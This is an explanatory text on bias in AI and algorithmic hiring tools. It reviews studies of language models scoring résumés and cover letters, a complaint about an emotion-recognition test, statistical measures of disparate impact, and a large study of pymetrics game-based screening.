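An employer can remove photographs, names and dates of birth before anyone scores an application. Ruth's application would still show her university, hobbies, languages and way of writing. A recruiter or a model may treat these as signs of intelligence, but they can also reveal her sex, ethnicity or class.

### A selective university as a proxy

Proxy discrimination occurs when a decision relies on a stand-in for a protected characteristic and so disadvantages a group. Some stand-ins reveal a person's group but nothing about their ability. Amazon, for example, abandoned an experimental résumé tool that had learned to mark down the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Other stand-ins are harder to judge because they carry information about both ability and group. Examples include career gaps, degrees from selective universities,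 and the high-school diploma at issue in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 US Supreme Court case behind the doctrine of disparate impact.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, 400 of whom could do the job well. Able people are more likely to have gone to a selective university. But group B is poorer, so its members are half as likely to have gone to one as equally able members of group A.

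| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Capable, with a selective degree | 200 | 100 |
| Capable, without one | 200 | 300 |
| Not capable, with a selective degree | 120 | 60 |
| Not capable, without one | 480 | 540 |

An employer that accepts only people with a selective degree passes 320 members of A and 160 of B:

16% ÷ 32% = 0.5

The degree does predict ability. Of the applicants who pass the filter, 62.5% are capable, compared with 40% of all applicants, and the figure is the same in both groups. An employer that checked only the people it hired would find nothing wrong. Yet the filter rejects three quarters of the capable people in group B and half of those in group A. Deleting group membership from the data wouldn't help, because the filter never used it. A test of the work itself might identify many of the 300 capable people in group B whom the filter rejects.

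Even people with the degree may not get full credit for it. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) cites an experiment by Gaddis in which Black graduates of elite universities such as Harvard got only as many replies from employers as white graduates of much less selective ones. A 2025 study of language models by Iso and colleagues found that recent models had become less biased by sex and race when matching résumés to jobs, but that biases related to educational background remained significant.

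### Anonymised résumés in Singapore

Several weak clues can reveal a group even if none of them does so alone. Suppose half of all applicants are women, and a résumé lists three hobbies that are each twice as common among women as among men. If the hobbies are otherwise unrelated, the odds that the applicant is a woman are

1 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1

That is a probability of 89%. By the earlier formula, a model trained on ratings biased against women would give this applicant 89% of the penalty without seeing her name.

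Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested this with résumés for 100 real job adverts in Singapore. An AI model wrote one nameless résumé for each job. The researchers then made 40 versions of each résumé by adding a short section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, with five versions for each sex in four ethnic groups: Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian. The work history and qualifications stayed the same.

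Google's Gemini 3 Flash could identify an applicant's ethnicity almost perfectly from the languages listed on a résumé. It needed more clues to identify sex. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.47 with languages alone, 0.77 with activities added, 0.86 with volunteering as well, and 0.98 with hobbies too. Human participants who saw all four kinds of clue did about as well. But the clues were deliberately stereotyped, such as volunteering at a mosque or baking pastries, and many real résumés would reveal less.

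Eighteen models then judged the résumés. The added details were irrelevant to the advert, so all 41 résumés for a job should have tied when the models scored each one separately. A group's résumés reached the top score only about 30% of the time on average, and the best and worst groups were about 6 percentage points apart. Résumés with Chinese and Caucasian clues generally did best, and those with Malay and Indian clues did worst. In this scoring test, men also ranked above women in all four ethnic groups.

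It is less certain that ethnicity caused these gaps, because the added sections differed in other ways, including leadership experience, which a model might reasonably reward. The sections for Chinese and Caucasian applicants include a chess club president, a rugby captain and a student council's head of welfare. None of the ten Malay sections lists a comparable position, and the ten Indian sections list only a sergeant in an ambulance brigade.

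Tan and colleagues have two replies to the worry that some clues are relevant to the work. First, the ethnic groups came out in a similar order in male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations. Second, when the résumés differed only in the languages listed, all four models they tried favoured the one with Mandarin. The second reply is much stronger because that version removes the leadership positions. The gap between the best and worst groups was 13.3 percentage points for GPT-5-mini, but only 0.8 for a model from Mistral. Mandarin could still be useful at work in a country where about three quarters of people are Chinese, although none of the adverts asked for it. Like the degree, it may indicate both ability and group.

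When asked to explain their decisions, the models showed a slightly larger average gap between groups, but about as many models improved as got worse. The paper's warning that explanations "may amplify bias" therefore applies to some models and shouldn't be taken as a general rule.

### Dialect, names and adjectives

Grammar can also reveal a speaker's social group. African American English has consistent rules, such as using "be" for habitual actions, but many people hear it as careless speech. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which this dialect led language models to suggest less prestigious jobs. Those models are now old. More recently, according to Tan and colleagues, Rao and colleagues (2025) found that language models were biased against Indian interview transcripts compared with British ones, and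 that features of the language explained the difference better than explicit mentions of nationality.

Most people write their résumés in standard English, so dialect probably matters more in chat-based screening and interviews. An interview transcript leaves out the speaker's face and voice but keeps their grammar.

In their own experiment, Keita and colleagues tested how names and wording affected models' salary estimates. They took 2,484 anonymised résumés and made twelve versions of each, one for a man and one for a woman from each of six racial or ethnic groups. The versions differed in name, title, pronouns, a clause about memberships and languages, and a few descriptive phrases. One administrator appeared as Mrs. Emily Walker, an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and as Mr. Ryan Allen, a "technical" professional and "technical lead". Five models estimated a salary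 for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior human-resources expert.

All five models gave the men higher estimates in both roles, by an average of 0.98% to 2.82%. For GPT-4o-mini the difference was $899. Differences by race were less consistent and would also be hard to interpret, because each group had its own membership clause, and the one for white applicants mentioned a university alumni network.

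The wording of the descriptions explains much of the gap between men and women. In a follow-up with 300 résumés, the researchers varied the descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns, and tested four models in two roles, ordinary recruiter and senior expert. Male-coded descriptions raised the estimate for every model in both roles. The male name, title and pronouns raised it for three of the four models in the recruiter role, but for only one in the expert role. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap.

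A higher estimate for a "technical lead" than for a "people manager" isn't clearly sex discrimination, because those could be different jobs. The gap would still disadvantage women if they tended to describe the same work in terms that lead to lower estimates, but the experiment doesn't show that they do. An AI model supplied the phrases about leadership and colleagues, and nobody checked with human readers how masculine or feminine they seemed. The effect of the name, title and pronouns is better evidence of discrimination, since none of those describes the work.

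### Why studies disagree about who benefits

Other experiments have found an advantage for women. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by An and colleagues in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones. They also cite Karvonen and Marks (2025), who added realistic context to a hiring task and found that interview rates were up to 12 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates. But Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found that models preferred white-associated names to Black-associated ones in 85% of tests.

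The studies' results differ partly because they tested different kinds of models. Wilson and Caliskan tested models that produce embeddings, which software can compare to find the résumés most similar to a job advert. By contrast, developers often train chatbots to avoid discriminatory answers. An and colleagues suggest that such training may have corrected for sex bias while leaving prejudices about Black men in place. The training could also overcorrect, which would fit Karvonen and Marks's result, but this is a guess.

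The result also depends on the task. A salary estimate is partly a prediction about the labour market, where women earn less on average. A model could therefore estimate a lower salary for Ruth than for an otherwise identical man while rating her the better candidate. If an employer used that estimate to set her pay, the prediction would come true. Small changes in wording can also alter the result. In another study by An and colleagues, the share of applicants a model accepted varied across 820 versions of the prompt.

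Webster's results show that the choice of model alone can change which group loses the most points, and how many. He gave the same prompt and résumés to 13 versions of eight chatbots, all free to use in mid-2025, and changed only the applicant's name and email address. For a human-resources job, Google's faster Gemini model scored white men 14.9 points out of 100 lower than an identical résumé with no name. The other groups lost between 3 and 6 points. Google's slower model scored Black men 6.4 points lower and changed the other groups' scores by no more than 2.

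Only three first names represented each group, and the penalty for Black men was not significant after Webster corrected for multiple comparisons. Still, an employer can't assume that a result for one model applies to another, even one made by the same company.

### Cover letters written by AI

A good cover letter used to suggest that an applicant could write well and had made an effort. It also favoured people with more schooling and those writing in their first language. Chatbots have made it weaker evidence of writing ability and effort, since almost anyone can now produce a polished letter in seconds.

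Using AI to write applications may help a capable engineer who writes poor English, but it can hurt strong applicants whose letters no longer stand out. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of Freelancer.com by Galdin and Silbert, which found that widespread use of AI made written applications much less informative and that high-ability workers got hired 19% less often as a result.

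Another problem is that the software reading the letters may give higher scores to some chatbots' writing. To study this, Pagan and colleagues took 50 real résumés for each of ten jobs and had eleven models write a cover letter for every candidate. Nine of those models then scored the applications from 1 to 10. Because every model wrote for every candidate, the researchers could compare different models' letters for the same person and job.

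When the evaluators saw only the letters, they scored those written by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.45 points above average and those written by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that runs on a laptop, 0.53 points below. Adding the résumé reduced the largest advantage to 0.12 points. The résumés of the stronger and weaker candidates differed by 2.25 points on average. Some evaluators also favoured their own writing. With the résumé included, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave its own letters an extra 0.22 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially no such preference.

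These differences can still change who gets through. In the worst pairing, where stronger candidates used one model and weaker candidates another, about 1.8 of every 25 stronger candidates lost their place because of the mismatch. "Stronger" here means that their résumé's wording was closer to the advert's. The evaluators mostly agreed with that classification, but nobody tested whether these candidates would do the job better.

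Pagan and colleagues present the small models as what applicants without a paid subscription might use. That probably overstates the disadvantage of being poor, because these applicants can also use the free versions of the big chatbots. People who write their own applications may face a larger risk. The paper cites work by Xu and colleagues in which models preferred résumés they had generated to equivalent human-written ones 67% to 82% of the time.

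### Emotify and autistic applicants

Tests can avoid most of the problems with résumés, because everyone answers the same questions and the employer doesn't need to know where applicants studied. But a test can still give someone a lower score because of a disability that wouldn't affect their work.

In October 2026, the ACLU (2026) asked California's civil rights agency to investigate Criteria Corporation, which sells a 20-minute test of emotional intelligence called Emotify. Unlike pymetrics' games, which compared applicants with an employer's existing staff, Emotify has right and wrong answers. In one part, which has 30 rounds, the applicant has three seconds per round to decide whether a word matches the emotion shown on a face. In the other two parts, the applicant judges what emotions a situation would cause and how best to manage them.

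The ACLU says Emotify closely resembles tests clinicians use to diagnose autism, and may screen out autistic people who could do the job. It argues that this probably makes Emotify a medical examination or an inquiry about disability, which US law forbids before a conditional job offer. These are allegations, and the ACLU's statement gives no pass rates for autistic applicants.

The company's defence of the test predates the complaint. On its *Emotify* product page, Criteria Corp calls the test job-relevant and "extensively validated", and says that it avoids the biases of self-report. The last point has some merit, because an applicant can lie on a personality questionnaire but has to recognise the emotion to do well on this test.

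The evidence on job performance is thinner. Criteria Corp's *Emotify Information Brief* (2020) reports that scores correlated at 0.77 when people took the test twice, about two weeks apart, and that they agreed fairly well with other tests of emotional intelligence. But the scores correlated at only −0.19 with self-reported conflict at work and −0.12 with self-reported trouble coping with stress. The brief calls these correlations strong. By the earlier formula, a correlation of −0.19 means that the lower scorer of two people would report more conflict about 56% of the time. The brief refers readers to case studies for further evidence but gives no results for autistic people.

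Criteria Corp's help page for *Emotify* describes the test as "appropriate for any role". Reading faces quickly may well matter for a hostage negotiator or a children's nurse, but it is harder to see why it should matter for an accountant, or why someone who needs five seconds to read a face should fail for not doing it in three. Men may also be at a slight disadvantage. *Emotional Intelligence Tests*, guidance from the US government's personnel office (OPM), reports some evidence that women tend to do better on tests of this kind.

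The ACLU had already challenged a questionnaire that raises the same issue. In a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission, the ACLU (2024) said it had filed discrimination charges on behalf of an autistic applicant who had encountered tests made by the consultancy Aon. According to Legal Dive, one of the tests has applicants rate how much they agree with the statement "I have difficulty determining how someone feels by looking at their face." An autistic applicant may lose points for answering honestly.

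### Equal scores from a model that can't judge

A tool can also give every group the same score because it hardly distinguishes between applicants at all. Webster calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality". In his experiment with names, the faster version of xAI's Grok looked perfectly fair on two of the three résumés because its average score for every group exactly matched its score for the same résumé without a name.

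Webster then tested whether the models could distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. He removed the names and submitted each of the three résumés for all three jobs. For the human-resources job, the faster ChatGPT model gave the human-resources manager 83 out of 100, a call-centre manager 61 and a finance manager 24. Grok gave them 92, 92 and 89. Whether a résumé matched the job explained 79% of the variation in ChatGPT's scores and none in Grok's.

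When Webster compared the scores résumés received for their intended jobs, all 13 models, including Grok, distinguished between the strong, middling and weak candidates. Some of the mismatched candidates might also have had useful skills, since someone who has managed a call centre knows something about managing people. But Grok's scores would have given a recruiter filling the human-resources job almost no reason to prefer the candidate with human-resources experience.

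Webster also wrote a résumé for a service worker who had no experience in finance. The résumé mentioned finance in irrelevant ways, such as overhearing conversations about working capital, and these terms considerably raised several models' ratings.

Grok was neutral on the first two résumés, but on the third, from an underqualified applicant for a senior fraud job, its average scores for the six groups differed by up to 4.2 points. ChatGPT's faster model was the best at recognising relevant experience, and its scores didn't differ by more than 2.1 points between groups on any of the three résumés.

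## Measuring disparate impact

A gap of a few points between groups' average scores, like those in Webster's experiment, matters to an applicant only if it changes who gets through. The usual measure of disparate impact is therefore the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines that US agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines as they stand in the regulations of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024), a gap too small to break the rule can still count as disparate impact if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if it rests on very few people. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the EEOC has sent a proposal to withdraw the guidelines to the White House for review. The impact ratio will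 probably stay in use even if they are withdrawn, since New York City's rules and most research on hiring tools use it too.

### Could the gap be luck?

Suppose a tool passes 100 of 200 men (50%) and 36 of 100 women (36%). The impact ratio is 0.72. To find out whether chance could explain the gap, statisticians use a two-sample z-test, which divides the gap by the amount that luck would typically produce:

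z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the pass rate of everyone combined, which is 136 out of 300, or 45.3%. So

z = 0.14 / √(0.453 × 0.547 × 0.015) ≈ 2.3

By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96. If the tool treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap that large in either direction 5% of the time.

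| Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 200 (50%) | 36 of 100 (36%) | 0.72 | 2.3 |
| 10 of 20 (50%) | 4 of 11 (36%) | 0.73 | 0.7 |
| 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) | 4,600 of 10,000 (46%) | 0.92 | 5.7 |

The second case has almost the same ratio as the first, but it would have been 0.91 if one more woman had passed. The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the guidelines gives a similar example, in which an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The ratio is 0.75, but if the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the Black selection rate would have been higher than the white rate. The agencies wouldn't normally act on numbers like these unless the pattern continued over time.

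The third case, by contrast, easily meets the four-fifths threshold, but chance is not a plausible explanation for its gap of four percentage points. If the rates had been equal, 400 more women would have passed. A z-test cannot show whether a gap of that size is large enough to matter in practice.

An insignificant result doesn't show that a tool is unbiased either. With equal numbers of men and women and the same rates of 50% and 36%, an employer would need about 96 of each for z to reach 1.96. A small firm could use a badly biased tool for years without getting a significant result in any single year. The EEOC gives this as its reason for relying mainly on the rule of thumb instead of significance tests.

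The ratio also depends on whether one counts the people who pass or those who fail. In another of the EEOC's examples, an employer rejects anyone with an arrest record, which excludes 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of others. The pass rates are 90% and 96%, so their ratio is 0.94, well above the four-fifths threshold, yet Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected. The agencies would treat that as adverse impact because the figures come from a large national sample.

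Finally, ratios multiply when the same group does worse at each stage. If a video interview and the human interview after it each have a ratio of 0.85 for women, both stages look acceptable separately, but the ratio for the whole process is about 0.72.

### Scores and rankings

Calculating a selection rate requires knowing who passed, but many tools only produce a score, and the employer chooses the cut-off. New York City, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, uses a "scoring rate" for these tools instead. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines a group's scoring rate as the share of its members who score above the median for the whole sample. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest group's rate. In the rule's example, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and 54.3% of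 the 92 men score above the median, compared with 44.7% of the 76 women, for a ratio of 0.82. Employers must publish these ratios, but the rule sets no minimum.

The median is convenient because it doesn't depend on the employer's choice of cut-off, but it can hide a disparity among the candidates the employer selects. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the top 20 scorers are 16 men and 4 women. The scoring rates are equal, so the published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, the ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 0.25.

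Even a constant gap in scores produces very different ratios at different cut-offs. The table assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that one group averages 0.3 standard deviations lower, the same penalty as in the earlier example of biased ratings.

| Pass rate of the higher-scoring group | Pass rate of the other group | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83.7% | 0.93 |
| 50% | 38.2% | 0.76 |
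| 10% | 5.7% | 0.57 |
| 1% | 0.43% | 0.43 |

Ruth's graduate scheme has places for 1% of its applicants. If it hired strictly by score, a score gap between groups that would look harmless in a tool that passes nearly everyone would more than halve the lower-scoring group's chances. A vendor can therefore improve the ratio of the groups' selection rates without changing the model, by recommending more people.

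Rankings need another kind of measure, because recruiters tend to start at the top and stop when they have seen enough. A shortlist of five men and five women looks balanced, but if the men occupy the first five places, a recruiter who reads only half of it will see no women. Some researchers give each place a weight that reflects how much attention it gets. A common choice for rank r is

Weight = 1 / log₂(r + 1)

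The first place then counts as 1, the second as 0.63 and the tenth as 0.29. The men in this shortlist get a total of 2.95 and the women 1.60, a women-to-men ratio of 0.54. But the weights are a guess about how recruiters behave, and they would be irrelevant for a recruiter who reads all ten applications carefully.

### When groups differ in base rates

An impact ratio does not account for whether the people who passed could do the job. Other measures do, but they can conflict with the impact ratio and with each other.

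Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants. In A, 500 could do the job well, and in B, 300 could. These shares, 50% and 30%, are the groups' base rates. In A, a tool passes 400 of the capable applicants and 100 of the others. Its designers have to decide what treating B equally would mean.

A fairness standard could require equal error rates, so that a capable person has the same chance of passing in either group, and so does a person who isn't capable. It could require equal predictive value, so that people who pass are equally likely to be capable in either group. Or it could require equal selection rates, which would bring the impact ratio to 1.

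| What is equal | People in B who pass | Impact ratio | Capable people in B who pass | Others in B who pass | Capable share of those who pass in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | 380 | 0.76 | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| Predictive value | 300 | 0.60 | 80% | 9% | 80% |
| Selection rates | 500 | 1.00 | up to 100% | at least 29% | at most 60% |

For group A, the last three figures are 80%, 20% and 80%. No row matches all of them and also has an impact ratio of 1. Better engineering can't remove the conflict, because the quantities are tied together. Let b be a group's base rate, t the share of its capable people who pass, f the share of the others who pass, and v the share of those passing who are capable. For every incapable person who passes, there are v/(1 − v) capable ones, and counting both kinds directly gives

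f = t × b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v

Suppose a tool passes the same share of suitable people in two groups, and the people it passes are equally likely to be suitable in both. If one group has a higher share of suitable people, the tool must pass different shares of the unsuitable people in each group, unless it never passes anyone unsuitable. Even a perfect tool, which passes everyone suitable and no one else, would have an impact ratio of 0.60 if 50% of group A and 30% of group B were suitable.

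The same problem affects scores presented as probabilities. Such a score is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the people given a 70% chance of doing well actually do well. A score calibrated for both groups must average 50% in A and 30% in B. Unless the score is perfect, the average score of the capable people, of the others, or of both will then differ between the two groups.

The conflict between these measures does not justify every disparity. In the earlier example of the selective degree, the two groups had the same base rate, so all the measures could have been equal across them. Only predictive value was equal, and the filter caused the gaps in the others.

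In hiring, the choice between these measures often depends on what data the employer has. An employer can calculate selection rates from its own records, but to calculate error rates it would need to know how the applicants it rejected would have performed, which it never observes. In an interview with Smith (2026) in *Q&A*, Sarah Bana, an economist who studies hiring algorithms, suggested letting a random subset of applicants through the screen and seeing how they do. Few employers will want to hire people their software would reject, but without something like this they can't know how many good applicants it screens out.

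The base rates may also be wrong if they come from supervisors' ratings, and a tool that reproduces the supervisors' prejudice will then look calibrated.

### Two jobs that average out

A vendor that screens for many employers can also get a good ratio by combining jobs that should be measured separately. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply for each of two jobs.

| | Black applicants who pass | White applicants who pass | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
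|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 600 | 400 | 0.67 |
| Finance job | 400 | 600 | 0.67 |
| Both together | 1,000 of 2,000 | 1,000 of 2,000 | 1.00 |

The selection-rate ratio for each job is well below four-fifths, but the pooled ratio is 1. A Black applicant who wants to work in finance does not benefit from the warehouse's preference for Black applicants.

Pooling applicants across jobs can also create a disparity that doesn't exist in any single job. Suppose 60% of both male and female applicants pass for one job, and 20% of both pass for another. If 80% of the men apply for the first job and 80% of the women for the second, 52% of the men and 28% of the women will pass overall. The pooled ratio of women's to men's pass rates is 0.54, although the ratio for each job is 1.

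Combining groups can hide disparities, just as combining jobs can. If a tool passes 60% of white men and Black women but 40% of Black men and white women, with equal numbers of each, the ratio of pass rates is 1 both between men and women and between Black and white applicants. Under the EEOC's guidance, there is no obligation to compare such subgroups, on the theory that a neutral procedure without adverse impact on the larger groups is unlikely to have an adverse impact on the smaller ones. New York's rule does require the comparison, but this leaves fewer people in each group. In the rule's "culture fit" example, the ratio for Asian women is 0.33, but there are only 12 of them.

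### From balloon games to a recommendation

Pooling mattered a great deal in the largest independent study of a hiring algorithm so far, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). It uses data from pymetrics, which sells game-based screening to large employers. The data cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

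Job applicants played 12 or 16 short online games on the company's platform. One measured appetite for risk by having players pump up balloons, which popped if they went too far. Others measured traits such as processing speed, trust, altruism or planning. Software turned each applicant's play into a long list of numbers and kept them for up to 330 days. Someone who applied for another position in that time didn't play again, and the next model used the stored results.

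To build a model, an employer chose at least 50 people who already did the job, and they played the games too. Their results were the positive examples, and random profiles from the company's database were the negative ones. The model learned to tell the two groups apart, so it was trained to recognize resemblance to current employees. Those employees weren't necessarily good at the job unless the employer chose them for that reason, and some of the random profiles may have belonged to people who would do it well.

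The model scored each applicant between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, models recommended 58.2% of applicants. Employers made the final decision, but a position received 2,404 applications on average, and the researchers think a human was unlikely to consider applicants who weren't recommended.

Pymetrics did try to prevent bias. *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?*, a 2019 paper on automated hiring in the UK, describes how the company checked the metrics from each game for negative effects on protected groups and released its checking software for anyone to use. An earlier audit, which Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues carried out with pymetrics staff and reported in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, supported the company's account of how it constrained its models. Bana told Smith that she had expected the algorithms to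 be "an example of best practice".

### Eighty-two positions

Across all applications combined, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is about 0.90, which looks fairly reassuring, and the company's own researchers had earlier reported the same kind of result. Bommasani and colleagues argue that it is wrong to pool the applications this way, because the US guidelines concern a particular job at a particular employer.

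They therefore ran a separate test for each position where enough applicants had given their race. A position counted as showing adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the z-test was significant. Of the 772 positions they could test for Black applicants, 136 (17.6%) met both conditions.

Some of those could be flukes. If a test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, 772 tests will give about 39 even if no position treats anyone differently. The researchers used a standard remedy called the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It starts from each test's p-value, the probability that luck alone would produce a gap at least that large, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The limit for the i-th of m results is

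0.05 × i/m

The method finds the last result that falls within its limit, then accepts that one and everything before it. Suppose five positions have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the method accepts the first three. Without the correction, the fourth would have been accepted too. The correction is meant to keep false alarms to no more than about 5% of the accepted results, on average.

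After the correction, 82 positions remained, or 10.6% of those tested. If the method worked as intended, about four of these should be flukes. There may be slightly more, because the researchers compared each group with whichever group did best, and the top result among several groups is often partly due to luck. They also note that the uncorrected figure may matter just as much in practice, since a regulator can investigate a single employer without testing hundreds of others.

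The 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.9% of all applications from that group, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. Popular positions are overrepresented among the 82, perhaps partly because a gap of a given size is easier to detect when a position has many applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions showed adverse impact, and these received 14.7% of their applications.

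News reports and press releases have muddled some of these numbers. Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) says that 26% of Black applicants applied to such jobs, but that figure is the share of applications, not applicants. It also says that selecting the groups at the same rate would have produced 40,000 more recommendations. That is the total for Black (11,513) and Asian (29,320) applicants, and is unrelated to the nearly 40,000 applications from Black applicants to the 82 positions.

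Dividing 11,513 by the 39,986 applications shows that, in the 82 positions, the models recommended Black applicants at a rate about 29 percentage points below that of the most favoured group, so these positions missed the four-fifths mark by a wide margin. In the pooled data, the gap between Black and white applicants is less than 6 points.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), by the researchers themselves, explains the difference with a warehouse job and a finance job whose disparities cancel out, as in the example above. Bana told Smith that this was "roughly the pattern we found". The published results look more like dilution, because only four positions showed adverse impact against white applicants and Black applicants still had the lowest rate in the pooled data.

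Nobody knows what caused the disparities. Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race, and mentions a friend's remark that taking risks means something different to a person at the poverty line than to someone who has never missed a meal. She also suspects that the employees who served as positive examples weren't very diverse, but she says the paper contains no causal evidence. The paper also doesn't show what the employers would have done without the software, so the data don't establish Stanford HAI's statement that these tools "increase racial bias".

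### Rejected by every model

When many employers buy hiring algorithms from one vendor, all of them may reject the same person. Bommasani and colleagues call this systemic rejection. They found that 10% of people who applied to four positions were recommended for none of them, as were 4% of those who applied to ten.

Some people would fail everywhere through bad luck alone. If decisions were independent, the probability of failing at k positions with selection rates s₁ to sₖ would be

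(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

If decisions were independent and every position had the average selection rate of 58.2%, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all of them, as would 0.02% of those who applied to ten. The study's baseline uses the actual rate for each position, so it will differ somewhat. But even if all ten positions passed only 40% of applicants, the baseline would be 0.6%, well below the observed 4%.

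The figure for ten positions is the less reliable of the two because only 522 people applied to exactly ten, and 4% of them is about 21 people. Those 522 may also be unusual, because people who get a job stop applying, so those with ten applications are more likely to be people who kept failing.

A simulation avoids that problem. The company ran 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants and got usable results for 939 of them. Every one of these applicants was recommended by at least 52 models. For each applicant, the researchers then drew random sets of models from those the person might plausibly have faced. If the models' decisions were independent, ten applications would bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, but with the real models it took 25.

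Agreement between models isn't necessarily a fault. If some applicants really are less suited to most of these jobs, good interviewers working separately would also tend to reject the same people. To show that ordinary hiring is different, the researchers used an experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Rejection by every employer was about as common in that experiment as it would be if employers' decisions were statistically independent. But Kline and colleagues had designed the résumés to be equally appealing, which removed most of the differences in quality that would make employers agree. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the agreement in the pymetrics data comes from sharing a vendor.

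One clear drawback of sharing a vendor is that if Ruth is ill when she plays the games, every model uses the same poor results for up to 330 days, whereas after a bad interview she can do better at the next company. A few of the models, 42 in all, also served more than one employer.

Employers that screen with language models could run into the same problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulates companies that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If ten companies chose independently, about 6% of applicants would get no interviews. If all ten used identical rankings, 75% would get none. Companies that used different models from one developer, or only the newest models, shut out somewhat more applicants than companies that used a random mix, but the increase was small compared with when they all used the same model.

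### What the pymetrics data leave open

The data end in 2022, and the games and models may have changed since. About 60% of applicants have no recorded race, which is a major reason the researchers could test fewer than half the positions for Black applicants. They expect they undercounted the affected people and positions. The missing answers could also distort the ratios in either direction if people who state their race differ from those who don't. Many applicants lived outside the United States, and the American rule doesn't apply there.

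The researchers also had no measure of validity, so they can't say whether the people the models rejected would have done the jobs well, or whether another model would have worked as well with less adverse impact. Under US guidelines, an investigation can start without that knowledge, but it would greatly affect the outcome.

*Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment. Harver's website describes the assessments as "validated for fairness across gender, ethnicity, and socioeconomic status", but that general claim doesn't address the results for individual positions.

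### A lottery would pass

Drawing names from a hat, which gives an impact ratio close to 1, would also do well on most of the other measures. Error rates would be equal across groups, because everyone, capable or not, would have the same chance of passing. Total rejection would be exactly as common as independence predicts. Only predictive value would show that the draw doesn't select for ability, since the people who passed would be no more capable on average than those who applied.

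Ratios can also be calculated only for groups that someone has recorded. The US guidelines call for records by sex, race and ethnic group, and the pymetrics data do not include disability. Even if they did, a position with 2,404 applicants might have only 24 from a group that makes up 1% of the population, which is too few to detect anything but a very large gap.

Employers rarely record attractiveness. To calculate an impact ratio for it, an auditor would have to have people or software rate every applicant's looks, and many applicants would reasonably object. A video tool could therefore favour good-looking people at every employer that uses it and still pass an audit by race and sex.

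## How such tools are audited

Most of the ratios in the last section require records that only employers and vendors hold. Auditors without them have to test a hiring tool in other ways, and what any auditor can learn depends largely on how much the company lets them see.

### What an auditor can see

Outside auditors can usually see only a tool's inputs and outputs. They can buy a subscription or pose as an applicant, submit whatever they like and record the scores. This can show that a score depends on something irrelevant, such as the bookshelf in the broadcaster BR's test of Retorio. But they don't know who really applied for a job, so they can't calculate selection rates, and they often have to guess why a score changed.

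An auditor with outcome data knows who applied, what the tool recommended and, ideally, which groups the applicants belonged to. Bommasani and colleagues had data of this kind from pymetrics. Such data can reveal a disparity among real applicants but not its cause, and usually can't show how the rejected applicants would have performed.

An auditor with the code and training data can look for causes of bias. They can check which inputs the model uses, who served as its examples of good employees, and whether the vendor runs the fairness checks it advertises. They can also retrain the model without a suspect feature and see what changes. But the code doesn't show how employers use the scores. An employer might choose a cut-off that the vendor never tested, or ignore the scores altogether.

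Auditors with greater access are often less independent, because a company that opens its code to an auditor can set conditions and may be paying for the work. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) describes this choice. A week after the researchers began testing software from Humantic AI, the company's staff noticed and offered to collaborate. To avoid a conflict of interest, the researchers declined, although collaborating might have let them examine the model and its data.

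### The same résumé in another format

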